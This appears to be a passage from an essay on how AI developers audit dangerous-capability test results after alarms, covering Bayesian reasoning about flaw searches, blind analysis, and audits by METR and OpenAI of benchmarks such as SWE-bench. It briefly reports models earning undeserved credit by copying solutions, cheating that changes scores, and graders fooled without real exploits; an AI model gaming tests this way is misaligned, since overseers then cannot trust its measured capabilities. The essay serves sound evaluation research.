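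Suppose instead that the developer sends every test to reviewers who don't know whether it raised an alarm. It announces a flaw only if the flaw is material, meaning that it was big enough, and pushed the score in the right direction, to have caused the alarm. This procedure finds such a flaw in 80% of the false alarms (64 cases) and 10% of the true ones (18 cases). After an announcement, the probability of danger is 18/82, or 0.22, which is close to the analyst's estimate of 0.2 before the test.

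| | Finds a flaw in false alarms | Finds a flaw in true alarms | Probability of danger if it finds a flaw | Probability of danger if it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search prompted by the alarm | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Blind review with a strict test of materiality | 80% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.91 |

These rates are invented for illustration. The search prompted by the alarm is better than the blind review at catching false alarms, but it also labels many true alarms as false. Its report that an alarm is false is therefore much weaker evidence than the same report from the blind review.

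The last column is easy to forget. If a team searches hard for an excuse and finds none, the analyst should be more worried than she was after the alarm. But she has to know about the search, and a developer has little reason to publicise one that failed.

She would also like to know how long the team looked. Suppose each week of searching has a 50% chance of producing a reportable flaw if the alarm was false, and a 30% chance if it was true. If the team finds a flaw in the first week, the probability of danger falls to 0.57. If it finds nothing for three weeks and then a flaw in the fourth, the probability is 0.79, higher than before the search began, because the three empty weeks are stronger evidence of danger than the flaw is against it. An analyst who knows only that a flaw turned up within four weeks should be at 0.65. So if two developers report the same kind of flaw in the same words,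 she ought to be more worried about the one that searched longer before finding it.

Kelly accepts the principle behind this. In one of his examples, everything I know about a man called Leopold comes from you, and you tell me only the bad things you hear. My low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until I learn that you are doing this, and then I should revise it. Kelly argues that, likewise, people who know they examine unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited. Anyone who reads system cards knows that developers have reasons to prefer some results, so ignorance is not much of an excuse.

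If the developer publishes the faulty questions and the model's answers, the analyst no longer has to guess at these rates. She can work out whether the flaw could have produced the score, and the engineer's hopes become largely irrelevant to that question. The engineer's hopes still affect which other flaws nobody looked for.

### Do people look harder at results they dislike?

The arithmetic assumes that an alarm makes a team search harder or more willing to call what it finds a serious flaw. Psychologists have evidence for both effects.

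In 1977, in one of the earliest experiments on this question, Michael Mahoney sent experts in behaviour modification a research manuscript about whether rewards undermine people's own motivation. That idea threatened the experts' approach, which relies heavily on rewards. Mahoney randomly assigned them one of five versions, all with identical methods but with different results or discussion. According to MacCoun's review, the experts thought better of the methods when the results suited them. The experiment's best evidence came from a relevant typographical mistake that Mahoney had not intended. The mistake was real, but the experts who received unwelcome results were significantly more likely to spot it.

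Peter Ditto and David Lopez measured the search more directly in 1992. They told students they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, each student put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so all the students saw the same result and differed only in what they had been told it meant. MacCoun reports that students who believed they had the deficiency scrutinised the test more and were over twice as likely to take it again.

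MacCoun acknowledges that wanting a second test after a frightening result is sensible. He still thinks the students were being defensive, because those with the bad result also rated the deficiency as less serious and more common than the others did. That argument isn't conclusive, because a student who feels well and has just tested positive has some reason to suspect that the condition is mild and that many other healthy people have it too.

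The death-penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues bears on how serious a flaw seems once someone has found it. They recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in different states, and the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half the students, the comparison between states showed that the death penalty deters murder and the before-and-after study showed that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the results for the other half, so each method supported each conclusion equally often. Students still rated the study that agreed with them as the better one. One supporter of the death penalty praised the careful selection of states in the comparison. Another supporter, who had read that the same comparison went the other way, complained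 of too many flaws in how the researchers picked the states.

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, gave advanced science students weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues and then showed them research of high or low quality. The students judged research to be better when it agreed with their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong.

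Koehler then sent questionnaires to practising scientists on both sides of the dispute about extrasensory perception. The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) summarises this study. Roughly 74 of 195 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 of 131 sceptics (30%) replied. Each assessed a report of an imaginary telepathy experiment. The reports varied in whether the experiment was well designed, with sound randomisation and blind judges, and in whether the result was positive or negative. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their own views. The sceptics did so somewhat more than the parapsychologists, although that difference was only marginally significant.

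The written comments are even more relevant to AI tests. Most were negative, and the well-designed experiment did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed one. When invited to criticise, these scientists found faults in good work too, which is the behaviour behind the 60% in the analyst's example.

These experiments don't provide a rate for AI developers. Most participants had no job or product at stake, and none knew the study they were judging as well as an engineer knows a test she helped to build. People at the same developer can also have different motives. A product manager may want the alarm to be false, while an evaluator whose work has attracted little notice may welcome the alarm and might not look hard for a fault.

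### The case that uneven scrutiny is rational

Kelly argues that it can be reasonable to examine unwelcome evidence more closely. How long to spend on a piece of evidence is a practical question, and the answer may depend on how much time you have. Scientists put far more work into explaining observations that conflict with an accepted theory than into explaining those that fit it, and few people think scientists should divide their time equally between the two.

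Lord and colleagues defended their own subjects, writing that someone with good grounds for a belief can't be faulted for giving more credit to studies that support it. Kelly rejects this. If two equally reliable authorities disagree about whether a hypothesis is true, and you believe the first one you hear and then discount the other for disagreeing, your conclusion depends on which one you heard first. A developer that trusts its first test and discounts any later test that disagrees has the same problem, because it would have reached the opposite conclusion if it had run the same tests in reverse order. The analyst in the running example is suspicious of surprising results but avoids this problem, because a second result that disagrees with the first also reduces her trust in the first.

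In Kelly's view, looking harder at a result is different from discounting it. Someone who looks for another explanation of an alarm may find a plausible one she didn't know of before, and how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations are available.

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) offer a mathematical defence of one of the most criticised findings in this literature, that people on opposite sides move further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. They imagine Alice, who thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters murder, but also 80% likely that most experts believe it doesn't. Bob holds the opposite views. Both assume that each study has a 90% chance of supporting the truth if the expert consensus is right, but only a 50% chance if the consensus is wrong, because researchers' biases then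 interfere.

Alice and Bob then read one study on each side. The probability of getting those two results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the consensus is right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is wrong, so the conflict between the studies is evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts probably doubt deterrence, so she becomes more confident in it, and her probability rises from 0.80 to about 0.88. Bob's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12, and both have followed Bayes' rule. A developer that believed outside evaluators tend to exaggerate danger could reason like Alice and be reassured by conflicting test results.

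Jern and colleagues don't claim that the original participants reasoned in this way, only that the experiment can't rule it out. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated one of Jern and colleagues' experiments with 314 American adults. Participants had to diagnose a patient with an invented disease, so nobody had much reason to prefer one answer. In one condition, the probabilities were set so that a perfect Bayesian would become more confident in an initial view. In that condition, 44.8% of people became more confident, compared with 30.5% in a control group, but the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. So polarization can arise without a motive, and in this experiment people polarized less than perfect Bayesians would have.

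Polarization may not be very common. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent, and MacCoun judged the evidence for it weak. He thought there was strong evidence that people rate studies more highly when they like the results, at least among people with extreme views. Part of that effect can also be justified on Bayesian grounds, since a surprising result is some evidence of a bad study.

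The findings about searching are safer to rely on. Neither Kelly nor Jern and colleagues deny that people look harder at evidence against their beliefs, and Kelly's whole defence depends on this being true. The dispute is over whether those people deserve criticism, which the analyst doesn't need to settle. If a team searches harder after an alarming result, its announcement of a flaw is weaker evidence, even if the search was reasonable.

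MacCoun describes one more defence, based on the cost of mistakes. Suppose someone has to decide whether to treat a model as dangerous. In the simplest version of the theory, she should do so once the probability of danger exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a dangerous model is three times as bad as restricting a safe one, the threshold is 0.25. Which kind of search was used then affects what the developer should do, because 0.60 is above the threshold and 0.22 is below it.

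MacCoun notes that when one mistake is worse than the other, a person can reasonably scrutinise one side's arguments more than the other's. Here the worse mistake is releasing a dangerous model, so passes deserve the extra scrutiny. A developer that checks its alarms harder than its passes can't use this defence unless it thinks a delayed or restricted product is the greater harm. MacCoun also limits the defence to yes-or-no decisions, so it can't justify different views of how strong the evidence is.

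Trying to be unbiased doesn't seem to help much. In a later experiment that MacCoun describes, Lord and other colleagues told some participants to try to be unbiased, but the effect remained. It disappeared when the researchers instead asked participants to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way. A safety team could ask itself the same question about any flaw it finds. Physicists go further and hide the result from themselves.

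### How physicists hide the answer from themselves

Edge's essay *Blind Analysis* explains that physicists tend to trust a measurement that matches the prediction and look for mistakes in one that doesn't, so they find errors in surprising measurements and miss those in the others. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005) reports at least circumstantial evidence that experimenters' preconceptions have biased past measurements.

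A physicist can introduce this bias without inventing any data. In most experiments, someone has to choose rules, called cuts, for discarding uninteresting or faulty data. *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides, warns that an analyst who can see how each cut changes the final answer may start to favor cuts that improve it without noticing. The slides give the example of Igor, a graduate student who wants to finish his degree. They also quote a complaint from a 1932 physics paper about "refinements which shift the results in the desired direction."

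In a blind analysis, researchers make these choices before they can see the result. One common method is to add a secret number to the result. Suppose a team is measuring how long a particle lives before it decays, and earlier experiments found 1.50 units. The team might proceed as follows.

1. A computer picks a random number, say 0.37, and adds it to every result before displaying it.
2. The team develops its analysis as usual. At one point the screen shows 1.92. Somebody corrects a calibration error, and it shows 1.89. The team can see that the correction moved the answer by 0.03, but not whether it brought the answer closer to 1.50.
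3. The team carries on looking for errors until it has completed a list of checks, and it stops for that reason and not because the number looks right.
4. It fixes the method in writing and agrees to publish whatever comes out.
5. It removes the secret number and finds that its answer is 1.52.

A team that discovers a mistake after the last step can still correct it, as long as the team says it made the correction after seeing the result.

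Physicists looking for a new particle can hide the part of the data where it would show up, choose their cuts using simulations and the remaining data, and only then look at the hidden part. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* mentions an astronomy collaboration that planned to distort its images of galaxies before they reached the analysts.

In a 2015 *Nature* essay, *Hide results to seek the truth*, MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued that other sciences should adopt the method. According to Inside Higher Ed, they proposed that a researcher or a program conceal data values, labels or both, so that people do as much of the analysis as possible without knowing what result it is producing.

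### Blinding the review of an AI test

A secret number alone isn't enough for a developer. The physicists in the example might be tempted to move their result towards 1.50, and the number hides where 1.50 is. A developer hoping to escape an alarm wants a lower score, and it can see that a correction lowered the score without knowing the score itself. A program would also have to hide the direction of each change, perhaps by reversing it at random.

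It is simpler to give the job to reviewers who see no scores. They would get the test questions, the answer key, the grading rules and the transcripts, which are the full records of what the model wrote and did. They would not see the model's name, the graders' marks or the threshold. They would list every question or run they consider invalid and explain why.

Transcripts are hard to disguise, because an expert who reads 50 attempts to break into a simulated network can tell whether most of them worked and may recognise a familiar model's style. The developer can make this knowledge less useful by mixing in transcripts from other models, both weaker and stronger, so that the reviewers don't know which runs led to the alarm or whether there was one.

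The developer should also keep the reviewers from deciding whether a flaw is material, because the answer depends on the score and the threshold. The reviewers can record which questions each flaw affected and whether it would have raised or lowered the score. Someone else, or a program, then applies a rule the developer wrote beforehand, such as recalculating the score without those questions and checking whether it still crosses the threshold. On the virology test from earlier, the reviewers would have written the same report for a score of 74 as for one of 85, although the ten faulty questions could change the outcome only for the lower score.

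This arrangement can also show how good the reviewers are. If the developer plants 20 known faults in the material and the reviewers find 16, they have caught 80%. If it includes 50 questions that specialists have already checked and the reviewers object to 30 of them, their objections are weak evidence of a real fault. With these two figures, an outsider can estimate the rates in the analyst's table with less guesswork. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, though, so the developer should treat 80% as an optimistic estimate.

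Symmetry reports that blind analyses are more complicated to design and take longer, that scientists may resent spending time on fake data, and that some doubt they need blinding at all. A developer close to a release has less time than a physics collaboration, and few people are qualified to assess a plan for making a pathogen. The developer might therefore reserve the full procedure for the few tests that could trigger its strictest safeguards.

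### Better and worse ways for a flaw to come to light

Few corrections will come with a blind review, so outsiders will usually have to judge from the developer's account of how it found the flaw. The table lists such accounts from most to least convincing.

| How the flaw came to light | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| Someone logged the fault before the run, and noted which way it would push the score | A developer that logs dozens of minor faults will always have one ready |
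| An automatic check that covers every run caught it | Somebody chose what to check for |
| Blind reviewers found it in a review that the developer carries out for every test | They may guess the result from the transcripts |
| Someone who didn't know the score came across it during other work | The developer may only pass on such discoveries when they are welcome |
| Reviewers who knew the score found it in a routine review | They may have looked harder because of the alarm |
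| The alarm prompted a search, but the developer set limits on it beforehand and reports searches that find nothing | The team still wanted to find something |
| The alarm prompted an open-ended search, which stopped when it found a flaw | Nearly any test would eventually have produced one |

A fault logged in advance is especially convincing if the entry is specific. A developer could use "The grader may be unreliable" to dismiss almost any result. With "The grader gives full marks to blank answers, which will raise scores", the developer could dismiss only alarmingly high scores, and only if the model left many answers blank. The specific entry also raises the question of why the developer ran the test before fixing the grader.

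This order assumes the flaws are otherwise similar. A flaw found through an open-ended search is better grounds for a correction than a vaguely described problem logged months earlier, if the developer publishes the flaw in full and anyone can confirm that it accounts for the whole alarm. How a flaw was found matters most when outsiders can't check the flaw themselves.

Developers can make the history easier to check with little effort, since software teams already keep dated records of faults. A developer could publish the dates when someone first recorded the flaw and when the team first saw the score, along with how many hours the team spent looking for flaws between them.

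### Flaws that only a strange result reveals

Some flaws near the bottom of the table should still be accepted, because many real faults go unnoticed until they produce a result that makes no sense. Physicists found a loose cable only because their neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. Similarly, suppose a model solves the hardest puzzles in a hacking test within seconds but fails the easy ones. Its developer would rightly suspect that solutions to the hard puzzles had leaked into the training data. Reviewers who examined those puzzles one at a time, without scores, might find nothing wrong, because blinding would hide the pattern of results that raised the suspicion.

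A developer that ignored such clues would make worse decisions, and it would be odd to trust it more for that. But it can have one group find a flaw and another decide how much it matters. The alarm can prompt the search, and the team that knows the test best can do the searching, even though it knows the score. The developer can then give the flaw, along with several from other tests, to reviewers who don't know which way the result went, and ask them which questions or runs each flaw affected and in which direction. A program can apply the materiality rule as before.

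Suppose this combination leads the developer to announce a flaw in 85% of false alarms and 15% of true ones. The developer would then announce a flaw in 68 of the 80 false alarms and 27 of the 180 true ones, so the probability of danger after an announcement would be 27/95, or 0.28. That is not far from the 0.22 under a fully blind review, and well below the 0.60 when the team both searched for the flaw and judged it. Most of the improvement comes from no longer counting trivial flaws, a change the developer can still make after seeing an alarming score.

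## Was the same fix applied to reassuring results?

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 hacking tasks, and its developer has set the alarm threshold at 60. The model passes 66, which is over the threshold. The developer's engineers go through the 66 passes and find eight in which the model had read the answer in a file the testers left behind. They mark those eight as failures, and the score falls to 58.

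Nobody has checked the 34 failures. Seven of them were correct solutions that the grading software rejected because the model had saved its answer under an unexpected file name. If the engineers corrected all 15 errors, the score would be 65 (66 − 8 + 7), which would still justify the alarm.

| What the engineers check | Score | Against a threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | Above |
| Passes only | 58 | Below |
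| Failures only | 73 | Above |
| Both | 65 | Above |

All eight of the engineers' corrections were right, and an outside expert checking them one by one would agree with each. But the verdict is still wrong, because the engineers removed only one kind of error. Before the corrections, the two kinds nearly cancelled and the score was only one point too high. Afterward it was seven points too low.

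A raw score is too high by the number of false passes minus the number of false failures. If the engineers audit only the passes, the corrected score is too low by the number of false failures. The audit therefore makes the score more accurate only if false passes are more than twice as common as false failures. The engineers can't know whether this is true without checking some failures.

The same problem arises when comparing models. If the grading software has a fault, it has probably mis-scored every model that took the test, including those the developer has already released. A developer that corrects only one model's score cannot fairly compare it with the others.

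### A repair to every model's curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that affected all the models it had measured, and most of its working is public. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing it. METR prioritizes measuring models whose horizons will help people judge the risks of autonomous AI.

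To estimate a horizon, METR has the model attempt about 230 tasks, typically eight times each. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the probability of success is one half. If β is large, the model's success rate drops quickly as tasks get longer.

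METR's software was supposed to choose the h and β that made the observed results most probable. But until 3 March 2026 it also applied a penalty proportional to β². Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop estimates from becoming extreme. It had no good justification here, and it made every curve a little flatter than the results warranted.

A flatter curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it pivots around a point within the range of task lengths. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and has a true horizon of four hours, with β equal to 1. If the penalty reduces β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through 80% at one hour, it reaches 50% at about 4 hours 40 minutes. For a weak model that completes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change moves the horizon from 15 minutes to about 13. For a model that completes half of the one-hour tasks,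 the horizon stays at one hour.

METR found in its own results that the penalty had tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with less effect on models in between. It had also lowered 80% horizons fairly generally.

METR made the penalty too weak to matter, applied the change to every model, and published the old and new horizons side by side. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, although their 80% horizons changed more.

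METR applied the same formula to every model, so it could not pick which ones the correction would help. This counts against the suspicion that METR was playing down the danger when the correction made the most capable models look up to 20% less capable. METR also publishes its code and data, so a sceptic can repeat the calculation.

### Equal treatment and equal effect

A fair fix applies the same rule to every result, but it needn't change every result by the same amount. If METR had cut all its time horizons by 10%, nearly every one would have been wrong. Anyone checking a correction should therefore look at the rule before looking at how much each result changed.

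Applying the same rule to every model is not enough, because the rule may change only one model's result. Suppose a developer ignores all tasks that take a person more than ten hours. If only its newest model has completed such a task, the rule lowers that model's total and leaves the older models' totals unchanged. The developer needs a reason for the rule that does not depend on which models it affects. METR had such a reason, because its software was not doing the calculation METR had intended.

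METR could easily have found rules with more convenient effects. After the correction, it tried several other ways of analysing the same results, showed how each would affect the horizons, and kept its main method.

One alternative was to use only private tasks. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and a developer might have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. Dropping the public tasks generally moved 50% horizons by 5 to 10% in either direction, but the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

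Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that its predecessor had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

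A developer with an eight-hour threshold could switch to private tasks after seeing the first figure, apply the switch to every model, and give a respectable reason for it. Opus 4.6 would then fall below the threshold. METR says using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that gave all models the same steepness best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

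In another exercise, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which stretched it towards long tasks. So correcting a grader's wrongful failure on an easy task may lower a model's horizon, even though it raises the number of passes. An engineer who audits only failures can't assume that her corrections make the model look more dangerous.

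METR was least sure about the task lengths. For many long tasks, it uses a researcher's estimate of how long a person would need, and it calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are probably too high on the whole, which would inflate the strongest models' horizons. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. With private tasks only, the same correction gave 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the main estimate.

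METR reported these figures separately from its main estimate, so readers can see both the error it fixed and the choices that are still open to debate. Most of the alternatives would have lowered recent 50% horizons, so the figure METR kept may be too high. METR acknowledges this and adds that the results of reasonable choices generally fall within its very wide margins of error. Scoring choices can matter far more than the choice of curve. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

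### An audit of failures

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from a much more selective set of results. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a change to the code, called a patch, which passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. The benchmark doesn't test a dangerous capability, but OpenAI tracks coding ability under its safety framework, and many hacking tests use similar automatic grading.

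OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

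They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a patch that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description. One problem's tests covered three bugs, but its description covered only one.

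The 59.4% figure covers only problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, so it isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems had no errors, the overall rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. Even that is above the 5 to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated earlier.

Reviewing only failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it can easily miss tests that accept incorrect work. If a test was so weak that almost any patch would pass, o3 would have passed it consistently, and the problem wouldn't have been among the 138. The engineers might have noticed a weak test on a problem that o3 solved only sometimes, but they didn't review any problems it solved reliably.

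The selection could also miss an unfairly strict test if the original fix was in o3's training data and o3 had memorized the required name. OpenAI checked for this kind of undeserved pass separately. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

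So OpenAI did not ignore inflated scores, although it checked for only one cause of them. Its selection also suited its question, which was about the failures. And it stopped reporting results on the benchmark rather than using the flaws to claim higher scores for its models. But with this selection, the 82 flawed problems can't show that models are better programmers than their scores suggest, because that also depends on how many of their passes were undeserved.

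### Wrong answers that passed

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already checked patches that had passed on the same benchmark. They had a language model write additional tests for each problem, then ran these tests on the passing patches and on the reference solution. Where a patch and the reference solution behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

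The researchers found gaps in the tests for 26 of the 500 problems. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those problems, 92 were wrong. They also repaired the program that reads the test logs, which raised the total number of wrong patches that had counted as passes to 169. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the second-place agent's fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, so the two tied.

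An audit like this can lower a simple pass rate but can't raise it. When Yu and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of problems, all 44 scores fell or stayed the same. Their method needs at least one passing patch, so it couldn't examine the 18% of problems in SWE-bench Verified that no agent had solved. Unfairly strict tests are most likely among those problems, and OpenAI's method works best on them.

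The two sets of findings can't be added together, because one counts flawed problems and the other counts wrong patches. Correcting the leading agent's score would also require regrading its failed patches for OpenAI's 82 flawed problems. The 53.6% figure has been checked more thoroughly than 55.0%, but without that regrading it isn't necessarily more accurate.

People can also check passing results against a different standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, a figure that accounts for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches.

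A maintainer may reject a working patch because the code is hard to read, so this result doesn't mean that half the passes were wrong. METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do, since the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback. But a developer could misuse such a standard on a dangerous capability test. If it asked experts whether they would be happy to use each successful attack program, but left the failures to the automatic grader, it might halve an alarming score without finding any errors.

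*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten tests of models on multi-step tasks and found some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. In an airline customer service test, the correct response to 38% of the tasks was to change nothing, so a program that did nothing scored 38%. In a web browsing test, websites had changed since the testers wrote the grading rules, which broke 13 of 46 problems and made one agent's score 28 percentage points too low.

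They also worked on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit real weaknesses in web applications and is close to what a developer would use to measure dangerous hacking ability. In one attack it covers, the model makes a database pause and infers secrets from the delay. The grader only checked whether the command to pause appeared in the database's log, so a model could pass by putting the command anywhere, even where it never ran. This fault raised scores by about 33 percentage points. A developer would be right to correct it after an alarm, and the correction might well remove the alarm.

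Zhu and colleagues recommend checks for both false failures and false passes. Testers can write a program that knows the right solution to each task and confirm that the grader accepts it, which tests for false failures. They can test for false passes by running a program that does nothing and confirming that the grader rejects it. Zhu and colleagues also advise investigating when a model keeps failing easy tasks, which may be impossible, or succeeds only on hard ones. Testers can do all of this before they know whether the model they care about will cross the threshold.

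### The replacement benchmark

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer problems. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken.

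This second audit looked for errors on both sides. An automatic filter examined all 731 problems, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each problem and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the full set). In the other, five engineers reviewed each problem and found 249 broken (34.1%).

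As before, many of the tests were too strict or checked for things the description didn't mention. But OpenAI also looked for weak tests, which inflate scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, and the agents did so for 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. An audit by the agents alone would have found fewer than half as many of these problems as the engineers did, so even an audit that looks for both kinds of error can be better at finding one of them.

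Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter did not flag, and the filter may have missed some kinds of fault more than others. The engineers also knew that every problem they saw was under suspicion, and "not broken" was not their most common answer for any problem. That could mean that the filter was very accurate, or that engineers who look for faults in any problem of this kind will find them. OpenAI could have told these explanations apart by including some unflagged problems in the reviews.

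*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the entire set, which found that 15 to 24% of the problems were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it counts only faults that deny models credit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models earned undeserved credit by copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

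### What a fair fix covers

A developer that has found a flaw after an alarm should apply the fix in four places.

- To all the items in the test, whether the model passed or failed them. The rule for handling a bad item must be the same too. In the hacking test, marking the eight undeserved passes as failures gives a score of 58%, but removing those tasks from the test gives 58 out of 92, or 63%. A developer that chose between these rules after seeing both figures could have either verdict.
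- To all the models that took the test, including competitors' models if the developer publishes comparisons with them.
- To earlier releases, because developers often judge a new model by how much it has improved on the last one. If a fix lowers only the new model's score, the improvement will look smaller than it was.
- To results that had cleared a model. A fault that made the new model look too dangerous may have made an old one look too safe, as METR's penalty raised some horizons and lowered others.

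Evaluators can't always apply a fix to every earlier result. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, after removing or changing some that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR chose to leave out that last group, but it disclosed the choice, and the new estimates moved in both directions. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

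The last item on the list applies to GPT-5. METR had earlier judged that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks, either from AI that automates AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. A 55% longer horizon is a reason to revisit that judgement. It may well hold, since METR later reached the same view of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose estimated horizon range of 75 to 350 minutes includes GPT-5's new figure of 214, though METR also relied on other evidence about the successor, such as its qualitative impressions and tasks that people scored by hand. A developer that revisits only alarming results would never check whether the earlier judgement still holds.

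A developer that can't repair its old results can at least avoid comparing old scores with new ones as though nothing had changed. A main author of METR's original time-horizon study wrote that different conventions for timing human workers could change horizons by more than 25%, and that consistency mattered most. This is good advice for measuring a trend, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. It is less helpful for a fixed threshold. If every horizon is 25% too long, the models are still in the right order, but a model reported at nine hours is actually below an eight-hour threshold.

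### When there isn't time to check everything

One objection is that audits take a lot of work. OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each of 138 problems. A developer with limited time might reasonably use it on alarming results, because these can delay a release and, when surprising, are somewhat more likely than passes to come from a broken test.

Finding a flaw usually takes much more work than applying the fix. A team might take weeks to discover that its grading software rejects certain file names. After repairing the software, the team can regrade every earlier model's saved answers, often in a few hours. In such cases, the effort involved is a weak reason to re-score only the alarming result, and a developer that does so needs another explanation.

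Searching every result for errors can take too long, but checking a random sample mostly solves this problem. Suppose a larger version of the hacking test has 1,000 tasks and a threshold of 600. The model passes 660, and the engineers have time to check 400 results. If they check only passes, chosen at random, and find that 48 of the 400 (12%) were undeserved, they will estimate that 79 of the 660 passes were undeserved and correct the score to 581. The margin of error is only about 13 tasks, so they will be confident that the model is below the threshold.

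Suppose they instead draw 200 passes and 200 failures at random. They find 24 undeserved passes (12%) and 40 undeserved failures (20%). This suggests about 79 errors among the 660 passes and 68 among the 340 failures, so the corrected score is 660 − 79 + 68, or 649. The margin of error is now about 28 tasks either way, twice that of the one-sided audit, but the whole range is above 600. The one-sided audit took the same amount of work but corrected only one kind of error.

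Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend sampling, with a statement of the uncertainty, when testers lack the resources to remove every flaw. The two samples don't have to be the same size. The engineers could check 300 passes and 100 failures, as long as they draw each sample at random and use its error rate to estimate the errors in its own group. A developer that thinks alarms deserve more attention can therefore check more of them and still examine the reassuring results.

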